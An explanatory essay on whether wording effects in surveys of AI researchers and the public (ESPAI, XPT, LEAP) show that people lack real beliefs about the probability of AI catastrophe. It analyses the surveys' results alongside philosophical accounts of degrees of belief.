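# Do wording effects show that people have no real belief about the probability of AI catastrophe?

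## What is disputed about stated probabilities of AI catastrophe?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of authors at leading AI venues, run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports this figure and also that answers elsewhere in the survey varied greatly with the wording. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the date was 2116 for a separate group asked about occupations instead of tasks.

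A stated probability is the number a person gives when asked how likely something is. It may report a belief the person already held, or the person may have produced it on the spot to satisfy the questioner. A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by how the question is put, including the form in which people must answer. Survey researchers, forecasters and their critics disagree about whether wording effects show that people had no probability in mind before the question, or only that questions measure people's views imperfectly.

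### How ESPAI and XPT collected their numbers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, describes how the team found its respondents. They took about 21,800 names from the 2022 publications of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitations described the survey only vaguely, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have no special reason to take part. After a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate, the team offered everyone $50.

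Every participant received a general question about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines will exist at some point, participants divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. Each participant then saw one of three narrower questions. The first was about AI advances in general and received 1,321 answers. The second specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and its 661 answers had a median of 10%. The third added a 100-year limit to the first question's wording, and its 655 answers had a median of 5%.

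This is a split-sample experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to groups and give each group a different wording. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be responsible. Each person answers only one version, so the experiment can show how much the wording shifts a group's answers, but it can't show how much any one person's answer would have shifted, which matters for this dispute.

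Respondents typed in their answers to the survey's numerical questions, and the team later cleaned the entries, changing "10%" to 10 and "<20" to 20. The second change is small, but it turns an upper limit into a single estimate, when the respondent may have had only a limit in mind.

The usual summary of such data is the median, the middle answer when all are ranked from lowest to highest. For the 1,321 answers to this question, it was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because very high answers pull the mean upward but not the median. The answers varied widely. The interquartile range, the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking, was 19 percentage points. Since the lower of those two answers cannot be below zero, at least a quarter of respondents must have given 19% or more. Much of the argument is about what this variation consists of.

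The Forecasting Research Institute used a different method in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which it ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants made individual forecasts, joined teams, argued, and revised both their numbers and their written reasons. The organisers gave prizes for the quality of those reasons. Accuracy on the long-run questions was harder to reward because the outcomes might not be known until 2100. For these questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and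 earned more for better predictions.

The tournament's definitions were tighter than ESPAI's. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median forecast was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. For catastrophe, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. ESPAI's 5% came from a version of its question that had no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment as well as death, so it does not measure the same thing as these figures.

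The XPT experts were also not a random sample of their fields. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a common concern. ESPAI and XPT are both useful, since ESPAI has a broader sample and XPT has more careful answers.

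### Two readings of the same answers

On the no-belief reading, most people who typed a number had no probability in mind beforehand. The survey required a percentage, so they made one up from cues in the question, and the number changes with the question because they had no prior belief to constrain it. ESPAI provides some support for this reading. Only 10.3% of respondents said that they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, and 7.6% said so about its timing. Grace and colleagues cite these figures for a different purpose, as a sign that the survey had not mostly attracted people for whom AI's future is an ideological cause. The figures are also consistent with researchers having given the question little thought before the survey, but they do not establish that respondents had no belief, since people can hold a view without having thought about it extensively,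 as most do on most subjects.

Those who think the disagreement is real accept that wording changes answers, but they say the changes are small compared with the lasting gaps between people who answer the same question. Their best evidence comes from XPT. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially moved the other side. If participants had made up their numbers on the spot, they ought to have given them up easily. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and more so the further off any embarrassing feedback was. Even that explanation assumes that participants already had a view, but their failure to move doesn't show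 whether the view was a probability or only a general sense that AI is dangerous or that alarm about it is overdone.

Both readings were argued in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The Institute had also surveyed members of the public, whose estimates of extinction risk fell enormously when they answered in odds instead of percentages. One reader asked whether the high estimates for AI came only from anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near numbers a person has just seen or has in mind. An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, replied that the experts "mostly had considered pre-existing views", so the method of asking would affect them less. The reader agreed that the effect would be smaller in experts, but said it could be much smaller and still change their estimates manyfold. That is a good reply, because prior views might explain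 why experts are less affected than the public, but only an experiment on experts can measure how much less.

Tom Adamczewski ran into the same problem in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), which reanalyses the 2023 ESPAI data on timing. Asked for the chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048, the middle half of experts gave answers from 1% to 60% by his calculation, which he calls "substantial disagreement". A footnote adds that the range is so wide partly because responses depend heavily on framing, and that "purists might wish to say that expert opinion is undefined or unstable" rather than that experts disagree. He regards this as a rather philosophical point and turns to what he considers its practical version, whether to combine the answers from different wordings or present them separately. He combines them because he thinks useful results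 require it, but keeps the separate results available.

The footnote concerns dates of automation, but the same problem applies to estimates of extinction. Adamczewski pooled answers about tasks with answers about occupations, and answers from people who estimated probabilities for given years with answers from people who estimated years for given probabilities. Some of his 1%-to-60% range must therefore come from differences between the questions, but not all of it does. Among people asked the same question, about the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 40 years, the 15th-percentile answer was 10% and the 85th-percentile answer was 95%, a gap that wording cannot explain.

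Differences among answers to the same wording could reflect different beliefs or numbers that people invent on the spot. Telling these explanations apart takes further evidence, such as whether the same people give similar answers when asked again.

"Undefined" and "unstable" also mean different things. A researcher whose opinion is undefined has no probability for a survey to find, while one whose opinion is unstable may sincerely hold one probability today and another later. The practical question depends on the philosophical one more than Adamczewski allows. Averaging the answers to two wordings is a sensible compromise if each wording gives a distorted measurement of the same opinion. If there was no opinion to measure, the average summarises how people respond to two questions and should not be reported as expert belief.

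### Absent, ungrounded and false beliefs

Critics of these surveys often confuse three complaints that need different evidence. Three researchers might all answer 5% for different reasons. The first had never considered the question before the survey and picked a small round number, so she had no belief to report. The second has told his friends 5% for years because of a film he once saw, so he has a belief but no good grounds for it. The third worked on the problem for months but overlooked something important, so her belief has grounds but is wrong. An invented number can still turn out to be a good estimate by luck.

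A single outcome rarely shows that a probabilistic belief is false, because a forecast of 5% is compatible with the event happening or not happening. Accuracy has to be judged over many forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of XPT's 172 questions now have known outcomes. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability, and domain experts 8.6%, to the outcome that occurred when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That counts against their accuracy on AI progress, but it is no reason to think they had no view. The Institute also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so the record so far does not show whose catastrophe estimates deserve more trust.

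Whether people have good grounds for their estimates is another separate question. Grace and colleagues concede that there are no established methods for making such judgments well, and that subject-matter experts have often forecast poorly. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, went further in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, saying that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". His remark is about how forecasts are elicited, and someone might hold a well-founded view about a rare event but state a percentage that doesn't reflect it.

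Grace and colleagues, who conducted ESPAI, argue that if a seemingly unimportant change of phrasing produces a large change in answers, then even the aggregate answer to any particular version is a poor guide to the truth. This inference is sound, since two very different answers to the same question cannot both be right, and it requires no assumption about what respondents had in mind. Concluding that respondents have no real belief requires the further assumption that a person who really held a probability would have given the same one under either wording, and the dispute is over that assumption.

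In September 2026, stated probabilities of AI catastrophe reached an audience far outside the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", had drawn more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios observed that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside increasingly hear a safety alarm, as they would if an aircraft maker gave the same odds for its next plane. If the figure is shorthand in this way, a researcher who says 10% does believe that the danger is serious and that nobody can rule it out, but this belief is less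 exact than the number suggests. People who compare the figure with the risk of a flight are likely to read it as closer to a measurement.

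## How far do the answers move when the wording changes?

Known wording effects in surveys about AI range from nothing measurable to a factor of several hundred thousand. A gap between two sets of answers is hard to interpret until we know whether the two versions of the question mean the same thing, because people can have good reason to answer differently if the meanings differ.

### Changes to the extinction questions

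Rewording a question does not always change AI researchers' answers. The smallest effect comes from a question about priorities. In the 2023 ESPAI, two groups of respondents read a definition of "AI safety research" and rated how much society should prioritise it. One group's definition gave four examples of such work. The other's was almost the same but added a fifth example, on finding and reducing bias in AI models. Across 1,329 answers, Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, and the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations.

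Answers to the three extinction questions differed slightly more. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2% for the general version, about AI advances; 10% and 19.4% for the loss-of-control version; and 5% and 14.4% for the 100-year version.

The 10% median for the loss-of-control version is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could destroy humanity. Someone might also use a fully obedient system to design a weapon. The general version covers both cases, so its probability cannot be lower than that of the loss-of-control version, yet its median was lower. No individual contradicted themselves, but since the groups were random, each group would probably have given similar answers to the other group's question.

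Chance is not a good explanation for the 3.2-percentage-point difference between the two means. The published standard deviations imply that random assignment alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.2 points. The 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10% for these two questions, from 149 and 162 people.

The effect is probably real, but the doubling of the median exaggerates it. People favour round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. In the loss-of-control group, 51.4% of people gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 41.2% or more in each of the other two groups. A difference of at most about ten percentage points was therefore enough to double the median.

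Adding a 100-year deadline changed the answers surprisingly little. A deadline can only exclude possibilities, but the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. Respondents may think that AI will destroy humanity within 100 years or not at all, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. Since the answers fit both explanations, the matching medians are weak evidence that people had a stable estimate in mind.

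Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, infers more from the match. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she argues that if researchers put the risk within 100 years at 5%, they must put the risk over all time at 5% or more. This works only if people's answers to the different questions are logically consistent. By the same argument, the loss-of-control group's 10% implies that researchers put the general risk at 10% or more, but the group asked directly about the general risk put it at 5%. "At least 5%" is still a fair summary of the medians, since no version produced a lower one, but the argument cannot make the figure more precise.

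Grace counts the question in which respondents divided 100% among five outcomes as a fourth version with a similar result, because its median for the "extremely bad" outcome was also 5%. The means differ more, at 9% for this question and between 14.4% and 19.4% for the three extinction versions.

Nearly the same people answered both questions, so a difference between groups cannot explain this gap. The answer format is a likelier cause than the difference in meaning. Anyone who wanted to put 60% on the worst outcome had only 40% left for the other four, whereas the extinction questions required only a single number. "Extremely bad" is a broader category than extinction, and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Both should have raised the answers, unless some people classed permanent disempowerment as merely bad. Question order may also have contributed,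 because the extinction question came at the end of the survey.

### Questions about timing

The larger wording effects in ESPAI are in the questions about dates. These questions are useful here because the same researchers answered them and because two of the formats are exactly equivalent. For each milestone, AI Impacts gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. It gave the other half a set of years (10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence) and asked how likely the milestone was within each.

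Some respondents were given periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and reported the probability that the milestone would be feasible within each. Others were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and reported the number of years it would take to reach each. Both groups were describing points on the same curve of probability over time, so someone who believes there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "50%" when given 20 years and "20 years" when given 50%.

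The two question formats produced answers that differed by a factor of two. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years collectively put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The 17-year gap between formats is larger than one of the paper's main findings, a 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

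Part of the gap may come from the analysis. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates stated their 50% date directly. But when someone who was given fixed dates put the chance at only 10% within 40 years, the team had to extend the curve far beyond any date in the question, and the result depends on the type of curve. Two people with the same belief could therefore end up with different fitted medians because they were asked in different ways.

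Some respondents also misunderstood the task. Across the timing questions, 196 people gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which cannot be right. The team removed these answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a survey of AI researchers and the public that used the same two formats. Respondents who were given fixed dates first read a short guide to percentages, which explained, for example, that anything above 50% means more likely than not. Such a guide may prevent simple mistakes, but it cannot show which format better captures what people think.

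The gap between tasks and occupations is larger and harder to interpret. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047 for tasks (from 1,714 people) and 2116 for occupations (from 774 people), a gap of 69 years. The date for tasks was also earlier in 2016 (2061 and 2138) and in 2022 (2060 and 2164). The 2023 dates for a 10% chance were much closer, at 2027 and 2037, so the disagreement is mostly about how long the last and hardest work will take.

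If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence. On this view, the 69-year gap is a wording effect. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard attributes it essentially to the change from "tasks" to "occupations". The panel, known as LEAP, is a regular survey of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. An author of the LEAP report replied that people can reasonably dispute whether the two ESPAI questions are equivalent.

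Bouchard's account leaves out other differences that Grace and colleagues list. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases might have led them to give later dates. From testing the questions, the team also suspects that some people thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both versions asked only about feasibility. AI Impacts would have to change one feature at a time to find out which of these matters.

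### Percentages and 1-in-X chances

The largest effect comes from members of the public. Karger and colleagues' full tournament report describes a survey of 912 college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside XPT. When participants answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then gave each risk as a "1-in-X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

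Later accounts of this result describe different risks, and both are right. Grace and colleagues describe a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in estimates of risk from AI, which fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Bouchard gives a factor of 750,000 for human extinction in general, where estimates fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million.

Unlike ESPAI, which split its respondents at random, this study took both sets of answers from the same sample, so the gap can't easily come from comparing different kinds of people. It could partly reflect that participants had answered before, or that time had passed, but neither is likely to make an estimate several hundred thousand times smaller. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in percentages and half of it in 1-in-X chances, so the ratio between the two risks changed much less than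 their levels.

The two versions are equivalent in that the event was the same and 5% equals 1 in 20, but the follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader suspected that the many examples of rare events mattered more than the format. Another expected the drop to persist with very few examples, arguing that in everyday life people mostly see odds used for remote chances, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for uncertain events, such as elections.

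The first reader proposed an experiment to separate the two causes. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as a 0.0003% chance of death by lightning. Another would see more ordinary events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five and a 1-in-100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. The examples would be responsible if estimates collapsed only in the first group, and the format would be responsible if they collapsed only in the second.

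Research on risk communication suggests that the format may affect the answers. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally judge a risk to be lower when they read it as "5%" than when they read it as "1 in 20". Someone who finds 1 in 20 more alarming than 5% may choose a smaller chance when answering in odds, to express the same degree of worry. That would lower the answers, as happened in the follow-up survey. But this research concerns how people read numbers rather than how they produce them, and a difference in how alarming two expressions sound seems far too small to explain a factor of 750,000.

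Very low probabilities are hard to express as percentages. One in 15 million is about 0.0000067%, and someone who thinks in whole percentages has no option between zero and 1%. The examples in the follow-up survey had the opposite problem, because they made chances of one in millions look ordinary. The experiment therefore shows that at least one of the two medians is a badly wrong estimate of the risk, but not which one.

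### Would experts respond in the same way?

Nobody took part in the follow-up survey as an AI expert, so its result may not apply to ESPAI respondents or the XPT specialists. Grace and colleagues say that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers "at some scale", though expertise and quantitative training could reduce it. The Institute's employee in the comment thread similarly said that superforecasters should be less sensitive to the switch from percentages to odds because they are more fluent with probabilities. The employee also admitted that the size of the effect had surprised the team, which had not thought much about this type of effect when designing the tournament.

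In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who write 5% mean something far smaller. A researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001%, but who felt they had to enter a whole number, would presumably enter 0% or 1%. And if 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what the many answers of 10% or 50% mean. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but reading them that way would not change the median.

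Her first argument is weaker than it looks. The college graduates also gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause, and people from the same sample later gave 1 in 15 million. They still answered 5%, even though they evidently had not rounded up a tiny number they already had in mind. Her second argument is better, because an effect that cut every researcher's answer by the same enormous factor would also have to apply to those who wrote 50%. But this argument does not rule out a large effect on those who wrote 2% or 5%, who are close enough to the middle of the ranking to change the median.

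Grace also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought more about AI should give lower numbers, since they would already have come across such examples. But in ESPAI, the median for the extinction questions was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought little or very little.

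The 2024 preprint also has a more dramatic comparison, but its tables conflict. One reports that 71% of the more thoughtful group put over 10% on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of the less thoughtful group. Another gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. At least one table must be wrong, so the medians for the extinction questions are safer to use.

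Even those medians are limited evidence about answer format, because all of these respondents answered in percentages. Grace and colleagues also point out that people may think a lot about AI because it already worries them. And people can think a lot about AI without having compared its dangers with lightning strikes.

Even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds and giving examples of rare events lowered the XPT experts' answers by a factor of 100 instead of 600,000, their 3% estimate for extinction caused by AI would become 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. That is below the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in percentages.

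LEAP may provide the missing test. The author who replied to Bouchard in November 2025 said the panel included experiments on framing and on the conditions in which people answer, and promised to share more about them. The Institute appears not to have published the results yet. AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, but in June 2026 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon".

The same author objected to Bouchard's use of the 1-in-X result as an example of framing. The author takes framing to be mainly about phrasing, and thinks the result reflects the difficulty of measuring low probabilities. The distinction is useful because a format that distorts estimates of one in a million need not distort estimates of one in three. It is less clear whether the format distorts an estimate of 5%, and many of the disputed answers are around that level.

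The Institute initially misreported the answers to one LEAP question. Panellists read three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the closest match to reality. The Institute presented the average answer for the "rapid" scenario, 23%, as the probability of that scenario, but a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a panellist might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. That panellist would predict a share of 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). The Institute corrected its report after Bouchard and another commenter objected. No group answered a direct question about the scenario's probability, so the size of the error is unknown.

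### Questions that do not name the danger

All of these surveys presented respondents with a particular danger or future, whereas an open question leaves them to think of one. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, that asked people to write down the top three possible causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. Rethink Priorities notes that an open question is more likely to capture threats already on people's minds and keeps respondents from selecting a risk they had never heard of.

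These figures are compatible with the college graduates' median of 2% for extinction caused by AI, because the two questions measure different things. More than half of the graduates gave AI some chance of destroying humanity when the survey named it, whereas about nine in ten people did not mention AI when they had to think of causes themselves. Someone could sincerely believe that AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction and still leave it off the list because nuclear war, climate change and pandemics seem more likely. The open answers show that few people thought of AI as a leading cause, but they don't show what probability the others would have given it.

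Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the ESPAI's 5% figure refers to literal extinction, because the extinction questions also counted permanent disempowerment. Someone thinking of a permanent dictatorship and someone thinking of everyone's death could both have answered 5%. She also reports that some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction when they could write freely, and that in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about other issues.

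The table below lists the measured effects, roughly from smallest to largest.

| Versions compared | Respondents | Answers | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research, with or without an extra example | 1,329 AI researchers, random split | No significant difference in priority | Nearly |
| Extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline or within 100 years | 1,321 and 655 AI researchers, random split | Medians 5% and 5%; means 16.2% and 14.4% | No, the deadline narrows the event |
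| Extinction or disempowerment, from AI advances or from loss of control | 1,321 and 661 AI researchers, random split | Medians 5% and 10%; means 16.2% and 19.4% | No, loss of control is the narrower event |
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes, or a single extinction estimate | Nearly the same AI researchers for both | Means 9% and 14.4–19.4% | Roughly, though "extremely bad" is broader |
| High-level machine intelligence, with fixed probabilities or fixed years | 1,714 AI researchers in total, random split | 17 and 34 years to a 50% chance | Yes |
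| Automation of all tasks or all occupations | 1,714 and 774 AI researchers, random split | 50% chance by 2047 and by 2116 | Disputed |
| Extinction caused by AI, as a percentage or as a 1-in-X chance after examples | Sample of 912 college graduates, with a follow-up | Medians 2% and 1 in 30 million | Yes, but the examples were new |
| Extinction from any cause, as a percentage or as a 1-in-X chance after examples | Sample of 912 college graduates, with a follow-up | Medians 5% and 1 in 15 million | Yes, but the examples were new |

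## What would it mean to have a probability before being asked for one?

Whether respondents had a probability before a survey asked for one depends on what counts as having one. Philosophers call the strength of a person's confidence in something a degree of belief, or credence, and usually place it on a scale from 0 to 1. They disagree about whether a credence is a number in memory, a readiness to bet or act, something other people attribute to a person to make sense of her conduct, or a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The same wording effect can be evidence against one of these accounts and expected under another.

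### A number in memory

On the simplest account, a person has a probability if she has memorized a number and can recall it, like a telephone number. Some people have such a number for AI catastrophe. A researcher who has told colleagues "10%" for years will probably write 10% or 1 in 10, depending on the answer format, and reading a list of lightning deaths first should not change her answer.

Wording effects are good evidence that most people don't have a probability of AI catastrophe stored in memory, since nobody who remembered 5% would report it as 1 in 15 million. But they could still have a belief about the probability, because people store few of their beliefs this way. Someone who has never wondered whether a giraffe would fit in her kitchen still believes that it wouldn't.

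Storing probabilities for everything would also be impractical. A person would need to know how likely each combination of events was to revise them properly when she learned something new. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. If the no-belief reading means only that respondents had no number in memory, it is probably true of most of them, but they also have no number in memory for most of their other beliefs.

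### A readiness to bet or act

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti separately proposed defining a person's degree of belief by what she would do. De Finetti used bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens. If a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 5 cents, her degree of belief in the event is 5%.

If her prices break the laws of probability, she can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose she took her prices from the ESPAI medians, 5 cents for a ticket on any catastrophe caused by AI advances and 10 cents for a ticket on one caused by loss of control. Someone could buy the first ticket from her and sell her the second, leaving her 5 cents down. She would stay 5 cents down if there were no catastrophe, and also if loss of control caused one, because the two payouts would cancel out. If AI caused a catastrophe in another way, she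 would owe a further dollar.

Ramsey preferred to start from ordinary action. A walker at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road, but sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. How far he would go out of his way to ask shows how confident he is. If the wrong road would add two hours to his trip, and he would take at most half an hour to go and ask, his degree of belief that he has the right road is 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%.

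A readiness to act can exist before anyone asks about it, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. On this account, a person may be poor at turning her readiness into a percentage, so different answers in percentages and odds do not show that she had no degree of belief. It would be much better evidence if her bets also changed with the wording, but the wording comparisons in ESPAI and the survey of college graduates all use numbers that people wrote down with nothing at stake.

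Bets work badly for extinction, because a ticket that pays out only after everyone has died is worthless even to someone who is sure it will pay. A possible substitute is a loan in which a sceptic pays a worried researcher $100 now and receives $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. But whether the researcher accepts also depends on how much she needs the $100.

In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) discuss a more general problem with bets. A person's confidence that something will happen can differ from her confidence that it would happen if she bet on it. Someone may be fairly sure that she will sleep well tonight, but much less sure that she would sleep well with her savings at stake. Her betting price would reflect the second level of confidence, although the question was about the first.

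Eriksson and Hájek (2007), in *What are degrees of belief*, also reject wider definitions based on preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who is more confident of some things than others but has no preferences among outcomes. He has no reason to accept or refuse a bet, yet he still seems to have degrees of belief. They conclude that degree of belief is a basic concept, which theorists should not try to define through behaviour. This avoids the counterexamples but leaves survey researchers without a simple test of whether a respondent has a degree of belief.

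People's ordinary behavior is also ambiguous evidence of what probability they hold. A researcher who leaves an AI company over safety might put the risk at 20% and have loved her job, or put it at 1% and have already wanted to leave, so we can't infer her probability from her resignation alone.

### What an interpreter would attribute

Some philosophers, including David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, respond to this ambiguity by looking at a person's conduct as a whole. On their approach, a person has a belief if attributing it to her, together with suitable desires, makes the best sense of what she says and does. No single choice or survey answer settles whether she has the belief.

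Suppose someone writes 5% in one survey and 1 in 15 million in another. She also reads about AI safety, argues for regulation, and pays into a pension she can't draw for 30 years. An interpreter could reasonably say that she takes the danger seriously but doesn't expect it to happen, and would have no good reason to choose 5% over 2% or 8%. On this account, wording effects limit how precisely the interpreter can describe her belief. The interpreter should give up attributing any belief to her only if those effects were extreme and the rest of her conduct showed similar inconsistencies.

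The usual objection is that many combinations of beliefs and desires may explain the same behaviour equally well. Interpreters also tend to assume that people are roughly rational, so they may find order that isn't there. Aaron Norby's *Uncertainty Without All the Doubt* (2015) reviews evidence from psychology and behavioural economics that people's apparent degrees of belief vary from one situation to another. Norby thinks philosophers have underestimated how widespread this is, and questions whether degrees of belief can predict and explain behaviour as well as they often assume.

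### Plain beliefs without numbers

The philosopher Richard Holton goes further and doubts that people have credences at all. He thinks that people mostly believe things outright, because a mind with limited memory finds it much easier to plan around a settled belief than around many weighted possibilities. When they notice that they don't know something, they take more than one answer seriously and plan for each, often without a view about which is more likely. They can also believe outright that an event has a 5% chance, just as they can believe that a train has eight carriages. The 5% is then part of what they believe and does not measure how strongly they believe it.

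Holton's account predicts wording effects. "A 5% chance" and "a 1-in-20 chance" mean the same thing, but a person can accept one description without working out that it commits her to the other. His evidence includes a survey that asked experienced physicians how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. Fewer than one in ten answered correctly when the information came as probabilities, but about half did when it came as numbers of women. This result makes more sense if the physicians were doing explicit arithmetic, which is easier with whole numbers, than if they were adjusting an inner degree of confidence. Adjusting a degree of confidence should have been easier with probabilities, since they were already in the right form.

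But the evidence concerns how people reason with numbers they are given. People may still have degrees of confidence that they cannot calculate with. *Games, Beliefs and Credences* argues that Holton's attack on credences fails, though it reveals constraints that a theory of belief must respect. Frankish (2009) observes in *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief* that people ordinarily talk about belief both as a matter of degree and as something a person simply has or lacks.

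The Lockean thesis is one way to connect outright belief with degrees of belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes it, a person should believe something outright if and only if her degree of belief in it is above some threshold. If the threshold is 90%, someone who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance should believe that it won't happen, while someone who gives it 15% should not. Any such threshold has awkward results. A person who gives each of two unrelated disasters a 6% chance should believe of each one that it won't happen. But she gives only about an 88% chance to avoiding both, so she should not believe that neither will happen.

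If Holton is right, the no-belief reading could be correct that researchers make up their percentages when surveyed, but wrong that they have no real disagreement. They disagree about something important if one treats AI catastrophe as a live possibility and another dismisses it.

### A range of probabilities

Isaac Levi and James Joyce kept the idea that beliefs have degrees but dropped the requirement of a single number. They represent a person's belief with a set of probabilities, and she believes only what is true on every probability in the set. If her set for AI catastrophe runs from 1% to 20%, she thinks it is less likely than a coin landing heads, but has no view about whether it is more likely than rolling a total of four with two dice, which has a chance of about 8%.

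The best-known objections concern whether such beliefs are rational. Adam Elga considers someone whose probability for an event ranges from 10% to 80%. She is offered two bets. The first costs her $10 if the event happens and pays her $15 if it doesn't. The second pays her $15 if the event happens and costs her $10 if it doesn't. Each bet looks bad at some probability in her range, so she seems free to refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee her $5. This is a serious problem for a theory of how people should decide, but it doesn't show that people have precise probabilities. Survey evidence is more useful for finding out whether they do.

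The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks for the percent chance of events such as living to 75 or losing a job. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence that people round their answers, some much more than others. A person might round to simplify an exact figure for the interviewer, or because she has only a rough idea. Manski and Molinari proposed using each person's answers across many questions to work out how coarsely she rounds, and then treating each answer as a range.

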